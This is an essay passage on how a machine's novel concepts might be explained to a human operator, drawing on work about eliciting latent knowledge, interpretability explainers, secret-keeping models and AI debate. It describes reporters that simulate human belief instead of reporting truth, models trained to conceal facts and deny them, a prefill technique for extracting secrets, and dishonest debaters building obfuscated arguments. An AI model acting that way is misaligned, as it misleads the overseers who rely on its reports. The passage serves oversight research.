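He tried it on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can step left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program started with random mappings between the old squares and the new ones and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one. The new second square corresponded to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle square was split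 about evenly between those two old squares. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as most people would expect.

But the result looks less sensible with a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old second square, the new second square would have a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, though nobody decided that the middle square was half as good. de Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle square, which the old model left out, comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours.

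For the reservoir, φ would probably map every low-contaminant sample to the same old state, with or without the pattern. Both kinds of sample would then get the same value, so the method would select rule A without anyone's input. The maps might still help identify questions worth asking. Here φ⁻¹ would divide one familiar state between two new ones, which is a sign that the old goal doesn't determine how to treat them.

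De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and hopes others will improve it. It works only for models with a finite number of states, becomes intractable for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and available actions stay the same.

### When a translation is guaranteed to exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be certain that its hidden variables, or latents, will translate into another's, whatever the other's model looks like. Their agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ.

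The guarantee depends on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything that connects the two observations, so that once Λ is known, X₁ says nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent satisfies redundancy if someone could work out its value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed box is approximately a natural latent. We can work out the temperature from any fair-sized portion of the gas, and once we know it, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion give us almost no information about those in a distant portion.

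Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent Λᴬ is natural and Bob's latent Λᴮ satisfies mediation, then Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ. The blog post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* explains the idea behind the proof. A latent that satisfies mediation contains essentially all the information the two observations share, while one that satisfies redundancy contains only information they share. Bob's latent must therefore include the information in Alice's.

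Conversely, only natural latents carry this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to cover both choices, Alice's latent must be a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Bob's latent, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one of the observations. Then

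H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. The theorem therefore says that the bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits.

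Nearly all of this small uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, for which the winner is almost a toss-up. If it were spread evenly over all coins, someone guessing the winner would be wrong about 1.6 per cent of the time. A translation can have a small average error and still fail badly on a few cases.

This matters for rare distinctions. If 8 per cent of samples are disputed, someone who knows only that figure has 0.40 bits of uncertainty about whether a given sample is disputed. If ε_med were 0.2 and ε_red were 0.1, the theorem would limit the uncertainty to 0.4 bits, which is no better than knowing the percentage. The bound also loosens as the number of observations grows. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

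### Does the guarantee cover machine-only distinctions?

Suppose the company samples the north and south ends of the reservoir every day. The pattern appears at both ends on 8 per cent of days and at neither on the rest. Anyone able to detect it could do so from either sample alone, so it satisfies redundancy. If it also accounts for any other correlation between the two samples, it is a natural latent, and the theorem might seem to imply that it can be translated into the operator's terms.

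But the theorem also makes assumptions about the operator. An operator unaware of the pattern might treat the two ends as unrelated once they know the contaminants. If told that each end has some unusual chemistry on 8 per cent of days, they would expect to find it at both ends on 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64 per cent, of days. The true figure is 8 per cent, so the operator and the system disagree about the observations. An operator who has noticed the coincidence but can't explain it agrees with the system about the observations, but their latents fail the mediation condition. The theorem doesn't apply to either operator, since it covers only distinctions that the other party's model already contains in some form.

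Even for those, it guarantees only that a function exists. An operator who memorised every reading from the north end would have a latent from which the pattern could be calculated, but would not have the concept. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words stand for which natural latents. They also point out that babies learn words from only a few examples, and infer that babies do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. If so, a few samples will teach "trell" only to an operator who has already almost formed the concept.

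The failed assumptions could still be useful. An operator without the concept can see that the two ends coincide far more often than they should. This suggests that their model is missing something, though it might not be the pattern the system found.

### Can a machine find the translation by itself?

Suppose someone invented a method that found translations automatically. It would take a trained system and a set of cases that people had labelled correctly. From these it would produce a reporter, a module that reads the system's internal computation and answers yes or no to one question. There is an informal argument that no such method could offer two guarantees that look quite modest:

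- **Safety:** the reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes.
- **Generalisation:** the reporter answers yes in at least one case that people could not have labelled.

Every yes is certain to be right, so we could add the new cases to the labelled set and run the method again. Each round would add at least one more case. As long as we could keep finding systems whose internal computations were useful for the question, the process would continue until it had covered every case, including those that nobody understands.

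Robotic surgery that turned a pet dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule, would leave the dog looking healthy, but it would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. Mirroring a diamond in the same way would do no harm. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness could not have labelled either case, but the finished reporter would have to treat them differently. According to the argument, it could do so only by knowing what people want from dogs and diamonds, which the labels did not cover. A reporter that did not try to judge such cases would need the same knowledge, since it would have to recognise that mirroring a dog is risky and turning it round is not.

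Critics have attacked almost every step. One objection is that a process can keep improving forever without making much progress. Suppose the task is to decide whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, and the reporter can handle essays of up to 100,000 characters. If a longer essay ends in a space, the reporter could delete the space and try again. Each round adds new cases, but the reporter never becomes able to handle a longer essay that consists of real words.

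The safety guarantee is also unrealistic. If each added case had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, and errors were independent, the chance that 1,000 additions were all right would be only 37 per cent. Other critics would exclude ambiguous cases from the start, or let the reporter answer "ambiguous". Defenders reply that recognising ambiguity already requires some knowledge of people's values, as the dog example shows.

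Several critics said that repetition cannot create information, so if the original labels don't settle a case, no later round will. The defenders allowed that the labels might settle more than we expect, with the rounds only working out the consequences. But a related objection reaches their own conclusion much more directly. If two rules agree on every label and disagree about a new case, a reporter that must never wrongly say yes has to say no. This makes guaranteed learning from examples impossible. It doesn't rule out all learning from examples, as the defenders worried it would, because ordinary classifiers come with no such guarantee.

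The defenders concede that they have no formal proof, but a short argument is enough for the reservoir. Rules A and B both reproduce all 200 of the operator's marks, so an automatic method could judge the disputed samples only by using something other than the marks, such as a preference for simple rules.

### Many translations fit the same answers

The labels may also leave it unclear which of the machine's categories the operator's existing words refer to. Suppose a machine has a separate category for each of six states of water, and the operator has labelled state 1 as clear, 3 as cloudy and 5 as muddy. Each of the other three states could be clear, cloudy or muddy, so 3³ = 27 translations are consistent with the operator's labels.

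Results in logic suggest this problem is very general. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and usually there are many. Many interpretations can be built from the contents of a large network. If training rewards a translator only when the operator's answers are true, the translator may link "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs, as long as the sentences are still true. Wentworth and Lorell start from a similar worry, which they trace to W. V. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions with entirely different internal structures.

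More labels would help, and so would testing how a translation behaves when something changes. Suppose the operator knows that a filter turns muddy water cloudy and cloudy water clear, and leaves clear water unchanged. In the machine's model, the filter takes state 5 to 3, 6 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 2, and leaves 1 and 2 unchanged. A good translation should give the same result whether we filter before or after translating. Only three of the 27 translations pass this test. All three call state 2 clear, but one calls state 6 muddy, one cloudy and one clear, so the operator would only need to label state 6 to choose between them. Without the filter, the operator would have to label all three remaining states.

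De Blanc's method uses actions in much the same way. Natural latents also narrow the choice, because any two natural latents for the same observations correspond one to one. If each has only two values, a single labelled example shows which value matches which. Another suggestion, based on how names work, is to record when each new distinction first appears in a network during training. For example, "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846.

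These remedies answer the objection fairly well for words the operator already has, but none of them supplies a word for the difference between states 1 and 2. A machine could predict how people will refine their words and use them in the refined sense, but that could make things worse. The owner in 1763 might open the vault and find a lump of what they call jade while the machine reports that the jade is gone.

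### Learning a language that does not translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of a way of thinking that is wholly untranslatable into our own. In his view, we can recognise something as a language only by interpreting it, which means finding that its speakers hold many beliefs we consider true. He objected to the idea that such schemes could be explained as different ways of organising the same world or fitting the same experience. Organising a cupboard means organising the things in it, he argued, so talk of organising the world assumes some things that both schemes can pick out. Saying that a scheme fits all possible experience just means that it is true, and he thought we have no grasp of truth for sentences we can't translate.

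This argument doesn't apply to the reservoir query, because the system's model isn't wholly untranslatable. The operator and the system share forty readings, and presumably the system also represents many things the operator can name, such as nitrate. Davidson argued separately that when translation fails only in part, there is no clear line between having different concepts and having the same concepts but different opinions. If the operator calls a disputed sample clean and the system classifies it as unclean, they may mean different things by "clean", or mean the same thing and disagree about the sample. A simulatability test would help tell these apart. An operator who passed it and still called the sample clean would probably be disagreeing with the system, as the grandmaster disagreed with AlphaZero's drawing move.

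Davidson's targets included Thomas Kuhn's idea of incommensurable theories, which Carey later borrowed. Davidson remarked that Kuhn had himself described the old theories in modern language. Kuhn replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) that his critics had confused translating a language with learning it. The French word *doux* applies to honey, wool, an under-seasoned soup and a gentle slope. English has no single word for all of these, but English speakers can learn to use *doux* correctly. No modern term can replace "phlogiston" throughout an eighteenth-century chemistry text. A historian learns it together with related terms such as "principle" and "element", and then teaches those words to the reader. Kuhn added that translation fails only locally, so the learner can rely on the many words that both languages share.

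Davidson could answer that once someone has learned "phlogiston", it is part of their language and translating it is trivial. This is right, but it doesn't help an operator who hasn't learned the word. For that operator, it matters whether the query can be stated in the vocabulary they have before the decision is due. The grandmaster who solved puzzles with an idea nobody could put into words also seems to fit Kuhn's account, since that player apparently learned something without a translation.

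A translation is enough if the machine only merges the operator's categories and the list is short. If it subdivides them or cuts across them, the operator has to learn something new. Kuhn later argued that two words for kinds of thing in the same vocabulary cannot overlap unless one kind includes the other. If he is right, someone who learned the categories {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 1} could not add them to "clear", "cloudy" and "muddy", and would have to keep two vocabularies apart, as a bilingual person does. The reservoir operator has an easier task because trell subdivides a category they already use, so they can keep all their old words and learn one new one.

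## Whether the explanation reports what the machine knows

Suppose the operator agrees to learn the new word, and the system explains it: "Trell is what water shows in the first days of souring." According to premise 3, an operator without the concept cannot check whether this is true. The closest research is on getting a system to answer a plain question truthfully, which looks like an easier task.

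### The diamond and the two reporters

In Christiano and colleagues' report on eliciting latent knowledge, written at the Alignment Research Center, a security system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's video so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted video people rate highly. Many plans are too complicated to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video. A plan that lets a robber swap the diamond for a convincing fake therefore gets the same rating as one that protects it.

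The predictor presumably represents the swap somewhere, or it could not have predicted the video so well. The researchers would therefore attach a reporter that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They could train the reporter on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in scenes that would fool people.

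Training could produce either a direct translator, which reports where the diamond is according to the predictor's computation, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. People judge the simple scenes correctly, so both give the same answers there, and training doesn't favor the truthful one. Labeling mistakes can make training favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 scenes out of 10,000, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while a direct translator that answers every scene correctly matches only 9,990.

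One proposed remedy is to collect labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the scene. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The person running the vault exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the label wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

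We could extend the remedy by having AI assistants teach people about transistors first, perhaps by breaking the subject into checkable parts or debating each other. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may take far fewer resources than anything resembling human science for acquiring some kinds of knowledge. A future system that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why. The assistants could run out of resources before they had taught people everything the predictor represents. This reply also supports the weaker form of premise 2, since it gives a general reason why a machine might pick up distinctions faster than anyone could teach them.

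Another possible remedy is to penalise a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it needs before it can answer. If the predictor works through events in order, it computes the diamond's location before it computes the final video. A direct translator can answer as soon as the location is computed, but a human simulator seems to need the video.

In the counterexample, a careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and he will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, it has determined that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as the predictor has computed *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so can answer earlier than the direct translator, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter.

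Christiano and colleagues drop a remedy as soon as they can describe one possible case where it fails, so their counterexamples don't show that the remedies would usually fail. At the time, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for every case at perhaps 50 per cent.

### When the question itself is missing

The vault's owner can at least ask about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to this "narrow" problem, in which the person already understands the question and anyone who knew what had happened would find the answer unambiguous. They explicitly exclude borderline definitions and "explaining novel concepts". They also accept that important events may happen that people have no way to ask about.

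Their examples show how much this leaves out. Suppose tiny machines inside Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number. People expect no explanation of such a choice beyond chance, so a reporter may say it was chance. If the machines make him say "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France, the reporter must not say that he learned it at school, because people would explain the answer that way and here it is false. In another example, people think that bad air, or miasma, causes flu. When ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter should say that miasma was present if they caught flu but not if someone poisoned them, and it never has to mention germs.

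A reporter of this kind could tell the water company whether its fish are dying. It could also describe the water in the operator's terms for years without mentioning trell, and it would still count as a complete success.

The report leaves the harder questions for people to settle later. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can put off deciding what they want. Christiano and colleagues sketch a formal version in which a person chooses whom to trust with the decision, usually a version of themselves from the near future. The person might prefer the self who had dinner to the self who missed it. The chosen self then chooses a successor, and so on, until someone understands enough to judge the distant consequences. The researchers concede that small errors at each step could lead the chain astray, but note that ordinary life carries the same risk. The plan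 also assumes that people can stay safe and keep their options open in the meantime. An operator who must decide within a week whether to release the disputed water may not have that time.

The vault research is also hard to apply to trell because the training examples would differ. To train a reporter about diamonds, people label the scenes they understand, but they could train an explainer, a module that turns concept vectors into English, only on concepts they already have. With "nitrate", the correct description is also the one people would accept, so an explainer that describes what the vector stands for would do as well as one that gives whatever description people find convincing. With trell, the second explainer could still give a convincing description, but the first could give none, because a direct translator fills in the person's own categories and the operator has no category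 for trell.

### Feeling informed

An explanation gives an operator a false sense of understanding if it leaves them feeling informed but conveys a different distinction from the one the machine uses. For example, an operator reads about souring, believes they understand, and from then on judges samples by signs of souring, although the machine is using a different distinction. Nothing in the exchange reveals the mistake. A confused operator would be safer, because they would ask for more help.

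Satisfaction is particularly weak evidence when a system has many possible explanations to offer. Suppose 1 in 100 is accurate, operators find an accurate one satisfying 90 per cent of the time, and they find an inaccurate one satisfying only 20 per cent of the time. If the system picks one at random and the operator is satisfied, the chance that it is accurate is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.04

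If the system keeps trying until the operator is satisfied, it will nearly always stop at an inaccurate one.

People do misjudge AI systems in roughly this way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. The paper also cites Wen and colleagues, who found that language models led people with little time or expertise to overrate answers and computer programs. In both cases people misread a result, but neither study tested whether an explanation had taught them the wrong concept.

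Researchers who study explanations can be misled too. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined language models that receive the activations of another model, the target, and answer questions about them in English. In one standard test, the target reads a phrase about a country and the explainer has to name the currency. Averaged over six tests of this kind, an explainer trained for the job was right 64 per cent of the time when reading the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The same language model, given the original text and no activations, was also right 64 per cent of the time, so the explainer's score is not good evidence that it could read the activations. With a second model, Ministral, the version without activations did better, by 68 per cent to 61.

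To find out whose knowledge the explainers were reporting, Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people. In one set, the details were typical of each person's name. In another, they shuffled the details between people, and in a third they made up the details as well. The explainer had not seen any of the biographies. Its accuracy on each person's country of origin was as follows:

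| Biographies the target learned | Text alone | Explainer with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Details typical of the name | 36% | 72% |
| Details shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Made-up names and details | 0% | 0% |

The results on the shuffled biographies suggest that the explainer was guessing from the names. Its answers fitted the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. The first row alone would suggest that the explainer was reading the target's knowledge, but the text-only model probably did worse there partly because it gave long answers and the test counted only the first twenty tokens. Li and colleagues warn that careless use of these methods may produce an "illusion of interpretability".

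The zeros may overstate the problem. In a related test with at most ten possible answers for each detail, a simple probe trained on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time, so the activations may not have carried the facts in an easily readable form. But the pattern of errors is still worrying for the reservoir, because an explainer that has never come across trell would probably give a fluent description of the nearest thing it knows.

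### Better explainers, familiar secrets

More varied training helps. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained explainers on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the words before or after a passage from the passage's activations. They then tested the explainers on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. One group of models gave hints about a word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never used it. The explainer named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used activations. In another test, a model followed a coded instruction, and the explainer identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent.

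The secret word appeared nowhere in the text the target was reading, so the explainer cannot have named it by repeating that text. This partly answers Li and colleagues' objection, but nearly four out of five answers about the secret word were wrong. The secrets were also all things that have names, and an explainer that can find "gold" in another model's activations already has that concept.

The secret-keeping models come from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). One of them adapted its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing the user's gender. Methods that read the activations helped an auditing model guess the secrets. The most effective technique was instead to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. This works when a model could state the fact but has learned not to.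 It can't get the word for trell from a system that has no such word, though a language model given the opening "Trell is" would no doubt complete the sentence anyway.

A simpler approach is to train a linear probe to read one fact from the activations, without using English. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to classify requests by the kinds of capability they call for, along three dimensions. On Llama 3.1, the probe got all three right for 94 per cent of requests. When the model was prompted with four examples and had to give the classifications in words, it got 68 per cent right. The activations therefore seem to contain information that is missing from the model's answers. But a classifier that only counted the words in each request scored 83 per cent, so most of the probe's success might have come from vocabulary. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's score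 fell to 60 per cent and the word-counting classifier's to 39. This shows that the probe used more than word counts, but also that it was much less reliable than its first score suggested.

A probe can sometimes recover the right answer from a model's internal states when the model gives a wrong one. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested this on trials in which models had to pick the right one of eight obligations and named a wrong one. The probe recovered the right one in 29 per cent of these trials for the median model and 65 per cent for the best, where guessing would get 12.5. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe estimated whether a model's reasoning had led to a correct answer. Its estimates were well calibrated, so answers it rated 70 per cent likely to be right were right about 70 per cent of the time. Yet with an 8-billion-parameter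 model, it rated 47 per cent of near misses and 81 per cent of another type of failure as more likely right than wrong.

The water company could have the same problem. A probe or an explanation could be accurate on average but do badly on the 8 per cent of samples in dispute. Researchers could measure these failures only because they had the correct answers, and nobody has the correct answers for what trell means.

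### Three checks and what they miss

The company does have correct answers to a narrower question, namely which samples show the pattern. It can therefore give the operator only the explanation, then run a simulatability test on samples the explanation didn't mention. In the vault, people mark the reporter's answers, which is why a human simulator can succeed. Here the test marks the operator's answers against the machine's own score, so an explanation that merely pleased the operator would lead to a poor result.

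Detecting a small error takes many test samples. Suppose the operator has learned a distinction that differs from trell on 5 per cent of samples, and applies it without mistakes. A test of 20 samples would miss the difference 36 per cent of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. It takes 59 samples to bring this below 5 per cent. If the two distinctions differ only in a drought, no number of samples from a wet year will reveal the difference.

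An explanation also usually contains claims beyond which samples belong together. Given the explanation "Trell comes from dying algae and does no harm," an operator could sort every sample correctly by looking for signs of dying algae, even if trell is poisonous. The machine's score can't confirm that trell is harmless, and the machine may not represent harm at all. To check, the company would have to test the water on something living. Premise 3 is therefore too strong. An operator without the concept can test whether an explanation picks out the right samples, but that test leaves its other claims unchecked, which may be the ones that decide the answer.

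A second check is to change the concept vector's contribution and observe how the system responds. Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero's vectors for strategic themes. The company could add some of the trell vector to a sample's activations and see whether the system rejects the water. If the verdict never changed, the vector would probably have little to do with rule B, so explaining the vector would do little to explain the rule.

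A changed verdict shows that the vector has an effect, but more than one description of the vector may fit. Suppose that in the toy network with two activations, the direction (1, −1) stands for trell and (1, 0) for cloudiness. An input with activations (1, 3) has a trell score of −2 and a cloudiness score of 1. Adding the trell vector twice gives (3, 1), with scores of 2 and 3. Both have risen, so if the system now rejects the sample, either could be the reason. Someone who suspected cloudiness could lower the second activation instead, which raises the trell score without changing the cloudiness score. As with the operator's shortcuts, though, someone has to think of cloudiness first. Large shifts can also produce activations that no real water would cause, and the system's behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary samples.

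The company might also train several explainers separately and trust a description they agree on. Agreement would be good evidence if their mistakes were unrelated, but explainers trained on similar text are likely to produce the same familiar phrase. Suppose each one wrongly gives "early souring" 60 per cent of the time, an accurate description 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise a description that no other explainer would give. Even if their outputs are independent, two explainers will agree on souring in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of cases and on the accurate description in 1 per cent. When they agree, they are right about one time in 37.

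Explainers of different designs should make less similar errors, but current methods barely work when the explainer is built from a different model than the one it explains. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to explain Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was 0 per cent, against 79 per cent for an explainer built from Llama. On the other five tests, Ministral scored between 5 and 20 per cent.

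Their study suggests a simpler control: checking what an explainer would produce without the activations. The company could give it the forty readings alone, or the activations from some other sample. If it still produces "early souring", the phrase comes from the explainer's general knowledge of water. Li and colleagues also propose testing an explainer on cases where it and the target would give different answers, to see whether the activations change the explainer's description. A change would suggest that the activations have some influence, but it wouldn't show that the new description was correct, so the operator would still need the sorting test.

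### Working out what the operator thought they were judging

Even if a false sense of understanding can survive these checks, a system might still be able to allow for it when interpreting the operator's answers. Lang and Forré propose that a system model what a person believed when giving feedback. If the evaluators rewarded the robot hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, the system should infer that they want it to grasp the ball, not hover in front of it.

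Suppose a person rates something that can be described by a list of features. Let λ list how strongly each feature is actually present, ε how strongly the person believes each is present, and *R* how much the person values each. The true worth is λ · *R*, but the person's rating is ε · *R*. A system that knows ε can work out *R* from the ratings, then apply it to λ to get the true worth.

In one of their examples, a person evaluates computer code by four features. The table shows how strongly the person perceives each one. The ratings are for someone who values a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1, validity at 3 and a security vulnerability at −5.

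| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Code D contains a vulnerability that the person missed. A system that took the rating at face value would infer that vulnerabilities don't matter, because valid code is worth 3 and this code is also worth 3. If the system instead accounted for what the person saw, it would find only zeros in the first column. The ratings would then provide no evidence about vulnerabilities, since any value from −5 to +5 or beyond would fit them equally well.

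Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true value of everything if the believed lists together span all the feature lists that can really occur. Here, one more piece of code is enough if it is valid and has a vulnerability that the person notices, so that they rate it 3 − 5 = −2. The system can then work out that a vulnerability is worth −5 and mark down code D as well, although the person never realises what was wrong with it.

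For the reservoir operator, the trell column contains only zeros, however many samples they mark. A system with this model would at least treat the value of trell as open, rather than mistake the 200 marks and all the later answers of "clean" for a decision about it. To fill in the column, the operator has to recognise trell at least once, so they still need a lesson.

The model is more helpful when the lesson has gone slightly wrong. Suppose the operator has learned to see trell wherever the water is cloudy. Their trell and cloudiness columns are identical, so their ratings determine only the sum of the two values. A sum of −4 might mean that they hate trell and don't mind cloudy water, or the reverse. The system can infer from the identical columns that it needs a sample in which the operator perceives one without the other.

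All this depends on knowing what the operator believes. Lang and Forré suggest getting the beliefs from a large pretrained model, either by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier saved version that may have the same blind spots as a person. This would deliberately create a human simulator and use it to interpret people's answers. They have not tested the idea, and they call its most precarious part the assumption that such a model is possible. A model prompted to think like a person may imitate what the person would say while its activations still represent what the person missed.

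The water company only needs to know what one operator believes about one pattern, so it could measure some of those beliefs directly. After the lesson, it could ask the operator how much trell each sample contains, and then whether the sample is clean. The first answers would fill in the trell column, including any mistakes the operator makes, and the system could use that column to interpret the second answers.

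## Getting an answer from an operator who never learns the concept

Suppose the week ends and no lesson has taught the operator to tell which samples contain trell. The company still has to decide what to do with the disputed water. According to premise 4, there is no way to get an answer without using the concept. A practical manager would probably ignore this claim and ask the operator about something they already understand, such as fish.

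### Asking about consequences

The system could describe what each rule would lead to and let the operator choose:

*Under rule A, the number of fish will halve in ten years. Under rule B, we will hold back 8 per cent of the water and bills will rise by £10 a year. Which do you prefer?*

The operator understands fish and bills, so they can answer without hearing the word "trell". The company can then use their answer to determine which rule to follow. Premise 4 is therefore false for any query where the system can predict the consequences of each rule, put them in familiar terms, and report all the ones that matter.

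The system learned from chemical readings and 200 marks, so it may have no information about fish. The company could test whether the pattern harms fish by keeping some in water that has it and others in water that doesn't. The people running the trial would use the system's score to sort the water, so they wouldn't need the concept. But a trial of a few weeks could miss slow harm, and the company would have to start it well before the decision was due.

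The consequences may also be unfamiliar. Suppose the fish stay healthy, but the system detects a change in their gut bacteria that no biologist has described. The operator would have no more idea what to make of this than of trell. The system could keep predicting further effects until it reached one the operator recognised, but each step would make the prediction less certain. If each of seven steps has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, all seven are right only 48 per cent of the time.

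Even when the operator is familiar with every consequence, the system has to choose which ones to report. Suppose the choice between rules A and B has ten consequences that matter equally to the operator, with six favouring B and four favouring A. If the system reports only three, it could pick three that all favour A, and everything it reported would be true. Even if it picked three at random, most of them would favour A a third of the time.

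Barnes and Christiano describe a deliberate version of this problem in *Debate update*. When they tested debates between people in front of a human judge, they found that a dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that were misleading as a whole. The opponent had to pick a single claim to dispute, so couldn't object to the overall impression. The researchers added a question to each round about which answer the claims together supported, and let the opponent dispute that instead. The water company could similarly have a second system look for consequences that the first one left out.

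Some operators also care about what the water is, apart from its effects. A vegetarian who asks whether a soup contains meat won't be satisfied to hear that the soup tastes the same as it would without meat. If the operator thinks of clean water this way, even a complete list of effects won't answer the question.

### Breaking the question into smaller ones

People can sometimes judge every part of a question that is too hard for them as a whole. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Beth Barnes described a way to train models that uses this ability. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then does a larger task by giving parts of it to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the two working together. After many repetitions, a single model does the work of a large tree of people, each handling a small piece of the problem.

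For the reservoir, "Is it safe to treat the disputed samples as clean?" might split into questions about fish, people and pipes, and eventually into questions as small as whether a certain fish was alive on Friday. If every question splits into ten, four levels of splitting produce 10,000 small questions. Debate is meant to spare people from checking them all. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements, after which a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In a recursive debate, one debater splits its answer into parts and the other picks the part it considers wrong, until the disputed part is small enough for the person to judge. The person follows only one path of four steps through the questions.

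The result depends heavily on how the debaters split the question. If they ask the operator whether each of a sample's forty readings looks normal, the operator will say yes forty times and conclude that the water is clean. An honest debater could object that the pattern is in the combination of readings and take the operator through the weighted sum one step at a time, but the operator still couldn't tell from the total whether trell matters.

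### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a more serious problem when they tested debate on physics questions. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument for a false answer so that neither side knows where the mistake is. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in the test. For the physics questions, however, they saw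 no easy way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. The researchers had written out less than half of two such arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 60 steps and each is independently 99 per cent likely to be right, the whole argument has a 55 per cent chance of being right. Checking steps at random helps little. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, someone who checks 100 of them will find the error 1 per cent of the time.

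Barnes and Christiano link the problem to the concepts experts use. Experts are often justifiably confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, because their concepts shorten the reasoning and they may trust those concepts from long experience. The water system might likewise infer in one step from the presence of trell that the water will go bad. An argument that avoids trell would have to work through the readings and their interactions, and even a debater who knew all about trell might be unable to find a mistake in it. An operator can therefore judge such a debate without the concept, but the argument will be longer and its mistakes easier to hide.

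### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that a debater gains nothing from a flaw nobody can find. One system, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits that claim in turn. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover receives

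*a* × (*t* − *p*)

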